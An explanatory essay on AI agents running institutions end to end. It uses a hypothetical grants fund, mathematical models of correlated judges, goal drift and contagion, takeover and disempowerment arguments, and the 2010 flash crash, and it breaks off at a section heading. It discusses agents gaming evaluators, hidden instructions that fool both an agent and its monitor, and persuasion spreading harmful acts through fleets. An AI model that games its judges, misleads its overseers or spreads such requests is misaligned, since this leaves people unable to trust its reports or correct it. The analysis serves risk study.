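# What goes wrong when AI agents set the goals, do the work and judge the results

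## What a closed loop of AI agents is

A closed loop of AI agents is an institution in which AI agents choose the objective, work towards it and judge the result, with no human in any of these roles. Most institutions divide the same jobs among people. A company's board sets a sales goal, the staff try to meet it, and auditors and customers decide how well they did. A research council picks a priority, laboratories do the work and referees read the papers. These arrangements often fail even when people run them. When agents fill all the roles, some of the familiar failures get worse and a few new ones appear.

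An agent here is a language model with tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and returns their output to the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with other companies' agents, describes the process as a cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. For example, an agent booking a trip searches for flights, buys one, reads the confirmation and moves on to the hotel. An agent is more autonomous when the cycle pauses less often for a person's approval.

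The setter chooses the objective, the doer works towards it, and the judge scores the work. The loop is closed when the system picks its own problems and an agent evaluates the results. OpenAI's early guidance, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), treats agents as pursuing goals that humans define, and sets aside "fully-autonomous systems that set their own goals". By contrast, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) allows for systems that generate their own problems instead of solving a fixed set, though these are rarer. It divides an automated research system into eight components, including the evaluator, the agents and their tools.

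### Degrees of closure

Most real cases don't go that far. The coding-tool company Cursor ran hundreds of agents for close to a week to build a web browser from scratch, and they wrote over a million lines of code. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes planner agents that explored the code and created tasks, worker agents that completed them, and a judge agent that decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Agents held all the roles within the project, but people at Cursor had chosen the browser, and people still review what such agents produce. Lin notes that the code from a second project, a three-week rewrite of part of Cursor's own product, still needs careful review.

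| Institution | Setter | Doer | Judge | Where people remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading firm | Partners, who choose the strategy and the risk limits | Trading programs | Profit and loss, at prices that outsiders pay | They own the money and can switch the programs off |
| Software team of agents with a human owner | The owner for the product, planner agents for the tasks | Worker agents | A judge agent in each cycle, the owner at the end | Overall goal, final review, release |
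| Fully agent-run body | Agents | Agents | Agents | Nowhere inside the loop |

The trading firm has automated almost all of its work, but outsiders still judge the results by choosing whether to trade at the price it offers. The software team is harder to classify because it runs a closed loop inside an open one. How closed it is in practice depends on how much happens between the owner's reviews and whether the owner can still follow it. A person who reviews a million lines of code after a week is formally the final judge but may be checking very little.

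The arrangement in the bottom row has precedents. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes a population of research agents in which no one, human or agent, tells a principal investigator what to work on, and institutions decide which proposals receive resources. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points to Agents4Science, a venue where AI systems are both authors and reviewers.

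### An imaginary grants fund

A donor endows a hypothetical charitable fund to help children read better, then has no further involvement. Each quarter, a board agent sets a target, such as a number of children who complete a reading course. Ten project agents spend the money on books, lessons and tutoring software, and each writes a report. Three evaluator agents read the reports and score them from 0 to 100. The board agent then moves money towards the projects with high scores and uses the scores to revise the target for the next quarter.

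This fund can go wrong even if no agent lies or rebels. The evaluators see only the reports that the project agents wrote, and the board agent sees only scores. If a child finishes the course and still cannot read, the evaluators will not know unless a report mentions her.

Törnberg sketches a grant system for research agents that gives people the roles they don't have in this fund. Human-governed institutions set the collective goals, agents choose their own methods, and rewards go to independently validated progress. He does not assume that even this would work. Rules that evolved among people rely on lasting identities and reputations, but an operator can copy or replace an agent at will, so experiments are needed to find out how agents respond to such rules.

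### What people supply without being asked

Human staff would contribute things to the grants fund that no job description lists. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. It also argues that the second influence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, the paper's case rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The contributions are easier to identify in something as small as the grants fund.

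One is a verdict from outside the loop. With human staff, a teacher complains, or a parent stops bringing her son, and someone at the fund hears about it. An outside anchor is any check whose verdict the agents in the loop do not produce, such as a customer's payment, a physical measurement or a proof checker. For the fund, it might be a reading test that schools set and mark themselves. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compares loops with the same agent and tools, varying only the kind of information that reached the evaluator. A loop that relied on its own verdict reached a good working version, then accepted changes that made it worse. A loop whose evaluator read the state of the outside system achieved more. The paper attributes the difference to the information the evaluator received rather than the evaluator's quality. The same team designed both the testbed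 and the arrangement that did best, so a replication would be useful.

Human evaluators also disagree with one another because they have different training and different dislikes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which draws on the company's own experiments with groups of agents, describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning that if one makes a bad decision, many others in the same position will probably make it too. Törnberg argues that agreement among agents that share a model or training data may therefore be very weak evidence that they are right.

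Slowness also helps people catch mistakes. When a committee meets four times a year, people have three months to notice a mistake before the next decision builds on it. Anthropic observes that current institutions are based on assumptions about oversight at human speed. Faster loops move too quickly for that oversight, as in the 2010 flash crash, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour.

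Finally, a person can stop the process and undo what it did. A treasurer can refuse to sign a payment that looks wrong, and she has reason to care because she could lose her reputation or end up in court. Shavit and colleagues suggest preserving this power by making agents "time out" until a human reauthorises them, requiring human approval for costly or irreversible actions, and preferring reversible actions when people can review them only afterwards. A second AI system is a weaker substitute for the treasurer than it looks. Shavit and colleagues also warn that an input that makes the first agent malfunction, such as a hidden malicious instruction, can do the same to the system that monitors it.

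People don't provide all this consistently. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that a user who must approve many actions quickly will think less about each one, and may end up approving them without real review. So the fair comparison for the fund is with a human committee that is tired and behind on its work.

### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

The fund wants children to read well, but it scores reports. The score is a proxy measure, a number that stands in for what the fund wants. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities.

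The law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four, and the fund could suffer from all of them:

- **Regressional.** A high score reflects good work plus a lucky error, so choosing the top scores also selects for luck. Suppose that score equals quality plus error, and that the two are independent and follow normal distributions with equal spread. A project that scores 20 points above average is then, on average, only 10 points better than average.
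- **Extremal.** A pattern that holds in the ordinary range breaks outside it. Detailed reports may come from well-run projects when reports run to ten pages, and tell the evaluators nothing when they run to three hundred.
- **Causal.** The board agent notices that good projects attach attendance tables and orders every project to attach one. The tables no longer separate good projects from bad.
- **Adversarial.** Project agents work out what the evaluators reward and supply that.

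How much harm follows depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, a measure equal to the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the effect is very weak. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, the relation reverses among the highest scorers, where a higher score goes with worse work. The harm to the fund therefore depends on whether a project agent can occasionally produce a very bad project with a report that all three evaluators rate very highly.

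Good early results do not settle that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that when AI models are trained, a high proxy score goes along with real quality at first, but stops doing so later as optimisation pushes the model towards unfamiliar outputs. A fund could likewise have several good quarters before its scores stopped reflecting real quality. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the damage grows as more optimisation is applied, and ten project agents working without breaks apply a lot of optimisation.

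A closed loop also makes a bad measure harder to correct. In a human fund, somebody who cares about reading will eventually notice the problem and change the measure. The board agent has only the scores to go by. If they rise because the reports have improved but the teaching has not, it will conclude that the target is working and raise it. Akhbari calls the difference between score and true quality the proxy-quality gap, and identifies the evaluator as the component most exposed to gaming. Nobody inside the fund can measure that gap, because every number they have comes from the evaluators or from the projects being scored.

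### Failures that belong to the group

Testing each agent thoroughly before leaving would only partly have protected the donor. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published the standard statement of the problem: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Its report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways in which a group can fail. One agent's error can cascade through the others. Messages can lose information. Agents built on similar models can fail on the same input, or talk each other into a false consensus. Agents can misjudge what other agents know, and objectives that make sense individually can combine badly. The analysis assumes that one organisation controls every agent. It concentrates on unreliability and mostly leaves out deliberate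 deception.

An emergent failure is a failure of the group that testing each agent alone would not reveal. Suppose tests show that each of the fund's three evaluators passes a worthless report 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will pass the same worthless report about once in 8,000 cases. If they share a model and always err together, this will happen once in 20 cases. The individual test results are the same either way, so the donor can distinguish the two situations only by testing all three evaluators on the same reports.

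Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is a mechanism by which a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. They list only failure modes, so the donor can't learn from the list how likely each failure is.

### Why anyone would close the loop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects some institutions to become mixtures of people and AI, while "others where agents outcompete on speed or cost will become agent-only". The forecast doesn't say when or how many, and it comes from a company that sells agents. Other firms are already trying to move in that direction. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reported in July that the startup Skyfall AI planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce business and let its AI run much of it, from pricing to finance, with less human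 involvement over time. The business would still have one outside check, because its customers could stop paying.

The case for closing loops is that agents do the work faster, more cheaply and at greater scale. They need no sleep, and a firm can copy a good one for the price of the computing power. The fund could use agents to assess applications that no human committee would bother with, such as a request for a $300 book grant when an hour of the panel's time costs more than that. It could also easily absorb the loss from a wrong decision about $300. Closing the loop may clearly be the better choice when stakes are small, mistakes are reversible and an outside anchor is readily available.

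Competition can spread the practice well beyond those cases. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give it up. Automated checks face similar pressure. Shavit and colleagues estimate that monitoring an agent with a second copy of the same model can double the running cost, which tempts competitors to drop the monitoring and charge less. At Cursor, Lin's team added an agent for quality control and conflict resolution, then removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. Removing it was probably sensible engineering, which shows that checks can disappear even when nobody chooses to be reckless.

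Reid and colleagues recommend convergent evidence because no single method of testing a group of agents is reliable enough. The same is true of methods for studying closed loops in general. Mathematical models give exact conclusions, but from assumptions that real agents may not satisfy. Investigations of market crashes document real damage done by trading programs, but those programs were far simpler than today's agents. Trading halts have a long record, but it is rarely possible to tell from it how prices would have moved without the halt. Experiments on AI judges and on groups of agents are well controlled, but most use short tasks that researchers invented. Simulated markets and societies can run for longer, but the losses in them aren't real. Deployed agents have real consequences, but the accounts of them come largely from the companies that built or ran them, and usually a person could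 have shut the agents down.

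## What mathematical models predict

Each of the four models below covers one way the grants fund can go wrong. The fund's goal can drift, its judges can make the same mistakes, its scoring can reward luck, and one agent's action can set off a long chain of others. The models are illustrations with round numbers as inputs, and nobody has fitted them to a real institution run by agents. They are useful for finding out which quantities matter, often ones a donor wouldn't think to ask about.

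### Drift of the goal

In a simple model, each goal the fund could have is a point on a line, with the donor's intention at zero. At each revision, the board agent moves the goal by a random step. The steps average zero and have a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. They are independent, so their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. After 100 revisions, the variance is 100 and the standard deviation is its square root, 10. A distance of 10 from the donor's intention would then be unremarkable, even though the board agent rarely moved the goal by more than 2 in a single revision.

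Now suppose the fund has an outside anchor. Before each revision, the results of the schools' own reading test pull the goal back by 10% of its distance from zero. This leaves 90% of the old gap and therefore 81% of the old variance, and the new step adds 1. The variance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, which is a spread of 2.3. The spread gets most of the way there in ten revisions. Without the anchor, it would reach 20 after 400 revisions and keep growing.

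Even a weak correction helps a lot if it is regular. Raising it from 10% to 50% only cuts the spread from 2.3 to about 1.2. The spread changes much more when corrections don't keep pace with changes to the goal. If the board agent revised the goal ten times as often, in steps of the same size, while the schools kept testing at the old pace, the spread would reach about 7.3 just before each correction. Speed is therefore a reason for concern even when every agent behaves well.

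The model optimistically assumes that the steps have no preferred direction. A board agent that learns from scores will probably lean towards goals that are easy to score. If it leans by 0.2 of a step each time, the goal will be 20 steps off after 100 revisions, plus or minus the random spread of 10. With the 10% correction, the same lean leaves the goal about 2 steps off. The model also assumes that the anchor is in the right place. If the schools test how fast children read aloud but the donor cared about understanding, the goal will settle around reading speed.

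### Judges who err together

The fund averages its evaluators' scores in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. If the mistakes are independent and equally large, averaging n judges divides the variance of the error by n. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation r, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single judge. The panel is then as precise as a smaller panel of fully independent judges, and the size of that smaller panel is the effective number of judges:

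effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.5 no panel is equivalent to more than 2 independent judges.

| Correlation r | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
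| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A donor with ten judges whose correlation is 0.5 could hire ninety more and gain almost nothing. Replacing the ten with another ten whose correlation is 0.25 would raise the effective number of judges to 3.1. With AI agents, a copy of an existing evaluator is the judge most likely to repeat the others' mistakes, but copies are cheap, so it is tempting to add them.

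The formula applies to average scores on ordinary reports and assumes the same r for every pair of evaluators. It does not predict how the panel would judge the rare report that could ruin the fund. Evaluators that make quite different errors on ordinary reports might all obey the same instruction hidden in a report, and a low r measured on ordinary reports would not reveal this risk.

The scores also would not reveal an error that all the evaluators shared. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* states that "in a monoculture, systemic failure presents as successful corroboration." A board agent that treats close agreement as a sign of confidence would put more money into a project that every evaluator had misjudged.

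### Selecting by score

In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, where quality and error have equal spread, half of a project's lead over the mean is luck, on average. The winner's score contains more luck when the field is larger. In units where the average project has quality zero and quality has a standard deviation of 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, because they combine quality and error. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.5. The winner's quality averages half of that, about 1.8.

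The fund has still done well. The winner has a quality of 1.8, compared with 0 for an average project and about 2.5 for the one a perfect judge would have picked. Searching more widely also helps, since the top scorer among ten projects has a real quality of only 1.1. If errors were always like this, the fund could let its agents generate any number of proposals and keep the top scorer.

When scoring errors are thick-tailed, a wider search can find a worse project. Suppose one report in a hundred contains something that adds 10 to its score, regardless of the project's quality. The chance that at least one candidate has this bonus is about 10% with ten candidates and 63% with a hundred, and a project with the bonus nearly always wins. The winner's expected quality is then about 1.0 when the fund chooses from ten projects and 0.8 when it chooses from a hundred, even though the winning score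 looks much better in the wider search.

Shared errors between the doer and the judge also make overestimates harder to detect. Suppose a project agent drafts 100 plans, scores them itself and submits the one with the highest score. It gives that plan 3.5, but the plan's true value is 1.8. An evaluator with independent errors would on average score the plan at 1.8, and the gap between the two scores would show how much the project agent had overrated it. An evaluator built on the same model, with the same errors, would score it at 3.5. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the expected score is 2.7. Re-scoring the chosen plan is therefore an easy and informative test, but only when the second judge makes different mistakes from the agent that chose it.

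If the board agent then sets next quarter's target at 3.5, no project in the field is likely to be good enough to meet it, and the easiest way to reach it is to find another favourable error.

### Chain reactions

In the fund, a project agent that revises its report causes the evaluators to score it again. A new score makes the board agent move some money, and the projects that lost money revise their own reports. The branching ratio m is the average number of further actions that one action triggers. One action leads to m others, they lead to m² more, and if m is below 1 the total is

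1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

When m is 0.5, each original action leads to two actions in total, including itself. The total rises to ten when m is 0.9 and twenty when m is 0.95. An increase of 0.05 in m can therefore double the fund's activity if m starts at 0.9, but would raise it by only about 11% if m starts at 0.5.

When m is above 1, the sum has no limit, and total activity depends on how many cycles pass before something stops the process. At m = 1.5, activity in the tenth cycle is 58 times its starting level, whereas stopping after three cycles would hold it to 3.4 times. The fund's staff would have more than two months to notice before the tenth cycle if each cycle took a week, but only ten minutes if each took a minute. Slowing the agents down doesn't change m, but it gives a person or a circuit breaker time to act. In the 2010 flash crash, a chain reaction of this kind spread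 among trading programs so quickly that people had little time to respond.

A record without runaway chains is poor evidence that m is below 1, because chains can also die out by chance when m is higher. If the number of further actions each action triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, about 42% of chains die out at m = 1.5. A fund that saw one or two chains die out this way could wrongly conclude that its agents settle down naturally.

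The model holds m constant, but in reality m would change as the chain grew. It would fall if the fund ran out of money to move or the project agents ran out of things to revise. It could rise if, for instance, agents reacted more strongly when they saw everyone else reacting.

### Populations of agents on a shared model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is the most elaborate mathematical treatment so far. The two Federal Reserve researchers, one at the Cleveland Fed and one at the Board of Governors, take tools that economists built for banks and apply them to fleets of agents, in finance and elsewhere. They describe the August draft as preliminary and the views as their own.

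One model starts with a shock that hits every agent at once, such as a bad update to a shared model. Each agent's loss is the common shock plus a private mishap, and risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In the worked example, the shock has a 3% chance of striking and a size of 1, and private mishaps average 0.15, so the average loss per agent is 0.18. The worst-case measure settles at 0.75 and remains there in simulations with up to 2,048 agents. Without the shock, it falls towards the average loss as the number of agents grows. The same mathematics limits a panel of judges to 1/r, because adding agents averages out private errors but does not reduce shared ones.

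Contagion needs a network. Each agent has links to a random set of others, and a compromised agent infects each of its contacts with some fixed probability. The branching ratio m is the average number of contacts times that probability. Below m = 1, an outbreak reaches a negligible part of a large fleet. Above 1, it can reach a share S of the fleet that solves

S = 1 − e^(−mS)

At m = 1.2 the share is 31%, and at m = 2 it is 80%. Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula against simulations with 4,000 agents. Dividing the m = 2 fleet into 16 isolated blocks limits an outbreak that starts in one place to at most 5% of the fleet. If an attacker starts an outbreak in every block, the total reaches 80% again.

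The model's more original step is to add persuasion. An agent can infect another through shared passwords or tools, or by making a harmful request look authorised. Suppose the technical links alone give m = 0.8, so that an auditor who checks only those links finds the fleet safe. If persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach nearly a third of the fleet. Adding the two figures depends on the assumption, stated openly in the paper, that an agent persuaded into a harmful act goes on to spread both kinds of infection. If it can only pass on the persuasion, the larger figure, 0.8, determines whether an outbreak spreads, and this fleet stays below the threshold.

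A Hawkes process, which seismologists also use to model aftershocks, can describe agents' behaviour over time. Harmful events arrive at a baseline rate, and each one temporarily raises the rate of further events, at the same agent and at others. When all agents are alike, the long-run rate is the baseline divided by 1 − m, where m is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. This is the continuous-time version of the simple chain reaction. When agents differ, a matrix records the average number of events that an event at one agent directly triggers at each agent, including itself. The process is stable only if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which takes the place of m, is below 1.

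Splitting a fleet with m = 1.5 into two separate halves lowers m to 0.75 if an agent cut off from half its peers triggers half as many events. If the agent instead shifted its attention to its remaining peers, m could stay at 1.5, so an operator would need to measure m again after the split.

Nagaraj and Lee construct a case where running different models, the usual remedy for shared errors, fails. The agents share nothing, but each copies 10% of its peers' average behaviour into its own in calm times and 60% in a crisis. Crises occur 3% of the time. The average loss is 0.17, and the average in the worst 5% of cases is 0.29, however large the fleet. The agents move together because they all start copying more at the same moment. Dividing them into groups that face separate crises helps, though slowly, and a crisis that hits the whole market would undo the benefit. These results depend on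 agents copying one another more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture that no experiment has tested.

Extra monitors add no protection against a danger that none of them can detect. A fund can keep one corrupted evaluator from swinging a panel's result by using the median score instead of the average, but the median is less precise when all the evaluators are honest. With normally distributed errors, the median in a large panel has π/2 times the variance of the average, so the median of 100 honest evaluators' scores is about as precise as the average of 64.

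The monograph's main policy conclusion is that no amount of monitoring lowers the chance of an irreversible disaster. If such events occur at rate Λ, the chance of at least one within time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), whatever the monitors do. The result assumes that the act is over before any reviewer can step in, so it applies only to acts of that kind. An agent's bank transfer qualifies if the money leaves at once, but not if it has to wait for a treasurer's signature, which is classed in the monograph as prevention. For the grants fund, this implies taking away the agents' power to make irrevocable payments, since watching how they use it will not be enough.

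In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) proposes a stylised model in which volatility and systemic risk depend on how varied the agents are, how tightly they are linked and how much they rely on the same infrastructure. He also studies how share prices moved after companies announced new agent capabilities, but says this does not validate the model. He thinks the most likely near-term outcome is that agents will work under human supervision, which would keep most of finance from becoming a closed loop.

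### Arguments about whole economies

Some of the best-known arguments about closed loops contain no equations. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch presents one as a story about software that can manage a company's staff. Companies that adopt it move faster, and the rest must follow or fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, in building materials, construction, power and precision manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web too heavily to shut it down. Eventually the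 web uses up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the strict ones give way. Every version ends the same way. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or shutting down one company would not stop the web, because a competitor would take its place. Critch therefore wants work on easing competitive pressure as well as on the goals of individual systems.

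The main objection in the discussion that followed was that the story assumes the failure it is supposed to explain, because a company whose AI managers were loyal to its shareholders would have no reason to maximise production. A loyal automated firm would also trade quickly and produce efficiently, but it would then give the proceeds to its owners, who want food and water. If those ran short, the firm would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure steel, and it would tell its board what was happening. On this view, the disaster requires AI systems that are disloyal to their own users, which is a familiar problem and not specific to groups.

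The reply was that an AI system can be more or less loyal. A system that makes the right choice 99.99% of the time still makes about a hundred wrong ones in a million decisions. A board may begin by meeting regularly to correct its automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, and it then makes more choices that the board would have disliked. Each board wishes the others would slow down, but would fall behind if it went first.

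This reply is convincing about how oversight could weaken but less convincing about extinction, because hungry owners would have every reason to bring back the meetings. The main disagreement is over how much oversight costs a company. If a firm with a careful board earns 1% less than its rivals, it can probably survive, and governments can probably insist on the board. If it earns half as much as its rivals, neither is likely. The story doesn't help to decide which case is more realistic.

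Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They think humans could lose influence through ordinary incentives, without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. States need human labour, which gives them a reason to serve their citizens. That need has also constrained culture, because societies whose ideas failed to keep people alive and productive fell behind. If AI does the work, a society could adopt ideas that are terrible for people and still prosper. Losing influence in one area makes losing it in the others more likely.

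The strongest published reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He accepts that wages may vanish but argues that people could still receive income. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and loyal AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Davidson agrees that most people could still lose power, but doubts that everyone would. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and strong motives to coordinate. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though technical alignment has been solved are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also notes that a gradual process gives people time to respond.

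Formal ownership is a weaker guarantee than Davidson's reply suggests. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. English kings did notice their loss of power, though, because they lost much of it through civil war and a revolution. The grants fund supports the pessimists better than the royal example does, because the donor has left and nobody still has a motive to watch it. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, and a person who has lost both wages and savings has nothing to fall back on. An AI system that serves a ministry may be loyal to the ministry rather than the minister. Davidson's reply works best where identifiable people stay rich, informed and interested.

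*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) turns part of this dispute into a bargaining model in which humans and AI gain from trade. In the model, those gains shrink to nothing as the AI's dependence on humans ends. The losses from a conflict can still protect people, but only while those losses and the remaining dependence together exceed the share of resources that humans need to live. The result that humans lose out requires an AI that wants the same land and energy they do, as one with insatiable goals would. An AI with no use for what humans own could leave them alone, and the paper acknowledges that humans would then lose nothing. The paper also allows the stronger party to be the people who control the AI, with everyone else as the weaker party. This is close to the outcome Davidson expects, and under the same assumptions, people outside the controlling group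 would fare no better than humans facing the AI itself.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a different, sociological objection. It argues that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. As disaster approaches, the people in them don't organise, strike or vote for someone who promises to stop it. Jedlička also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can bring down a sound bank. In terms of the drift model, his objection is that Kulveit and colleagues left out the correction. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, though resistance can correct a drift only if people notice it and still have some means of stopping it. Parents whose children could not read might campaign against the grants fund, but they would first need to know that it existed and was failing.

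### The numbers that are missing

None of this work supplies the real values of r and m, though the predictions depend almost entirely on them. The table of judges shows how much depends on r. An institution with a branching ratio m of 0.95 is busy but stable, while at 1.05 its activity grows about 60% in ten cycles and keeps growing. Nagaraj and Lee say they calibrated none of their parameters to a real deployment or market.

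Researchers can measure r directly by giving several models the same questions and counting how often they fail together, and experiments on AI judges have begun to do so. The branching ratio is harder to measure because, when it is near 1, activity varies so much from run to run that any estimate is unreliable. Nagaraj and Lee set m to 0.95 themselves in simulations, and the estimated rate of events was still too variable to include in their error figures.

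Aggregate records of real failures also can't be used to tell why agents failed at the same time. One agent's failure may have spread to the others, the agents may have copied one another, or they may all have received the same bad input. Distinguishing these causes takes an experiment, such as changing which agents may send messages to which and checking whether failures still cluster. Records of disasters that affect a whole fleet are also scarce, since an operator may have seen only one or none.

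Even an accurate measurement of r and m would soon be out of date. Operators change their agents' instructions, which affect how readily agents follow one another, and a developer can update a shared model overnight. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that operators validate the whole fleet again after each model update, because the old values were measured on agents that are no longer running.

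## Investigations of crashes in automated markets

Trading programs took over much of the work in share and futures markets years before anyone built agents from language models. Exchanges time-stamp the orders these programs send, so investigators can study market failures in more detail than failures in most institutions. Two cases are especially well documented. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, programs at many firms drove prices down together. In August 2012, a single program at the broker Knight Capital traded out of control for 45 minutes. People chose the strategies and owned the money in both cases, so neither was a fully closed loop.

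### Liquidity, futures and fast traders

Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. It depends on the orders waiting at the exchange, each an offer to buy or sell a certain quantity at a certain price. A large sale uses up the highest bids first, then lower ones. If few bids are waiting, the price drops quickly.

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and in May 2010 each contract represented a little over $50,000 of shares. An investor who fears a fall can sell E-minis instead of selling hundreds of shares in different companies. A fund called SPY, which trades on stock exchanges, tracks the same index. Traders called arbitrageurs keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

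High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They trade a great deal but hold few contracts at a time, because they lose money on those contracts if the price falls. They supplied much of the liquidity in the E-mini market, but no rule required them to keep trading when conditions became dangerous.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote and released that September. In that account, prices had been falling all day and liquidity was already thin. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further falls. Later research identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The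 program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

At first there were enough buyers among high-frequency traders, investors with longer horizons and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling SPY or individual shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell by about 3% and SPY fell with it, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the findings.

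The fast traders then sold mostly to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, and ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The official report called this a "hot potato" effect. By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left in the E-mini market, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Prices stabilised after trading resumed at 2:45:33, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its pre-crash level. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it then sold the other 40,000 within minutes.

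Many individual shares were still falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Falling prices had triggered automatic sell orders, including many from small investors, but there were very few bids. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled these trades.

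### Why this was a small closed loop

The selling program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. This is reasonable on most days, because a busy market usually has many willing buyers. On 6 May, much of the volume came from fast automated traders reselling contracts rather than holding them. Their trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster and gave them more contracts to resell. The program's selling rate therefore depended partly on reactions to its own sales. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this was an extremal failure.

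*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post published the day after the official report, described a feedback loop in which selling raised volumes and made the program sell faster. Kyle, an economist who studied the trading records, also concluded in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the hot-potato volume sped up the sale and probably increased its effect on the price.

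This made the program much faster, and it finished in about twenty minutes. Over the previous three days, volume averaged about 2.4 million contracts per 405-minute session, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes. At double the volume, it would still have taken seventy minutes.

If each contract the program sells leads to v contracts of trading in total, the program will respond by selling another 0.09v. Roughly, the loop sustains itself if this branching ratio exceeds 1, which requires v to be above about 11. The fast traders traded 135 contracts for each one they kept in those 14 seconds, so a value above 11 is conceivable, but that is a different ratio and none of the investigations measured v.

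The loop also had a delay. The program responded to volume over a whole minute, so it could react only partly to a burst of trading that began 15 seconds before the pause. In those last seconds, the fast traders were reacting to prices and to one another much faster than the program could. The volume rule therefore explains the speed at which such a large order reached the market better than it explains the final plunge.

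### The dispute over causes

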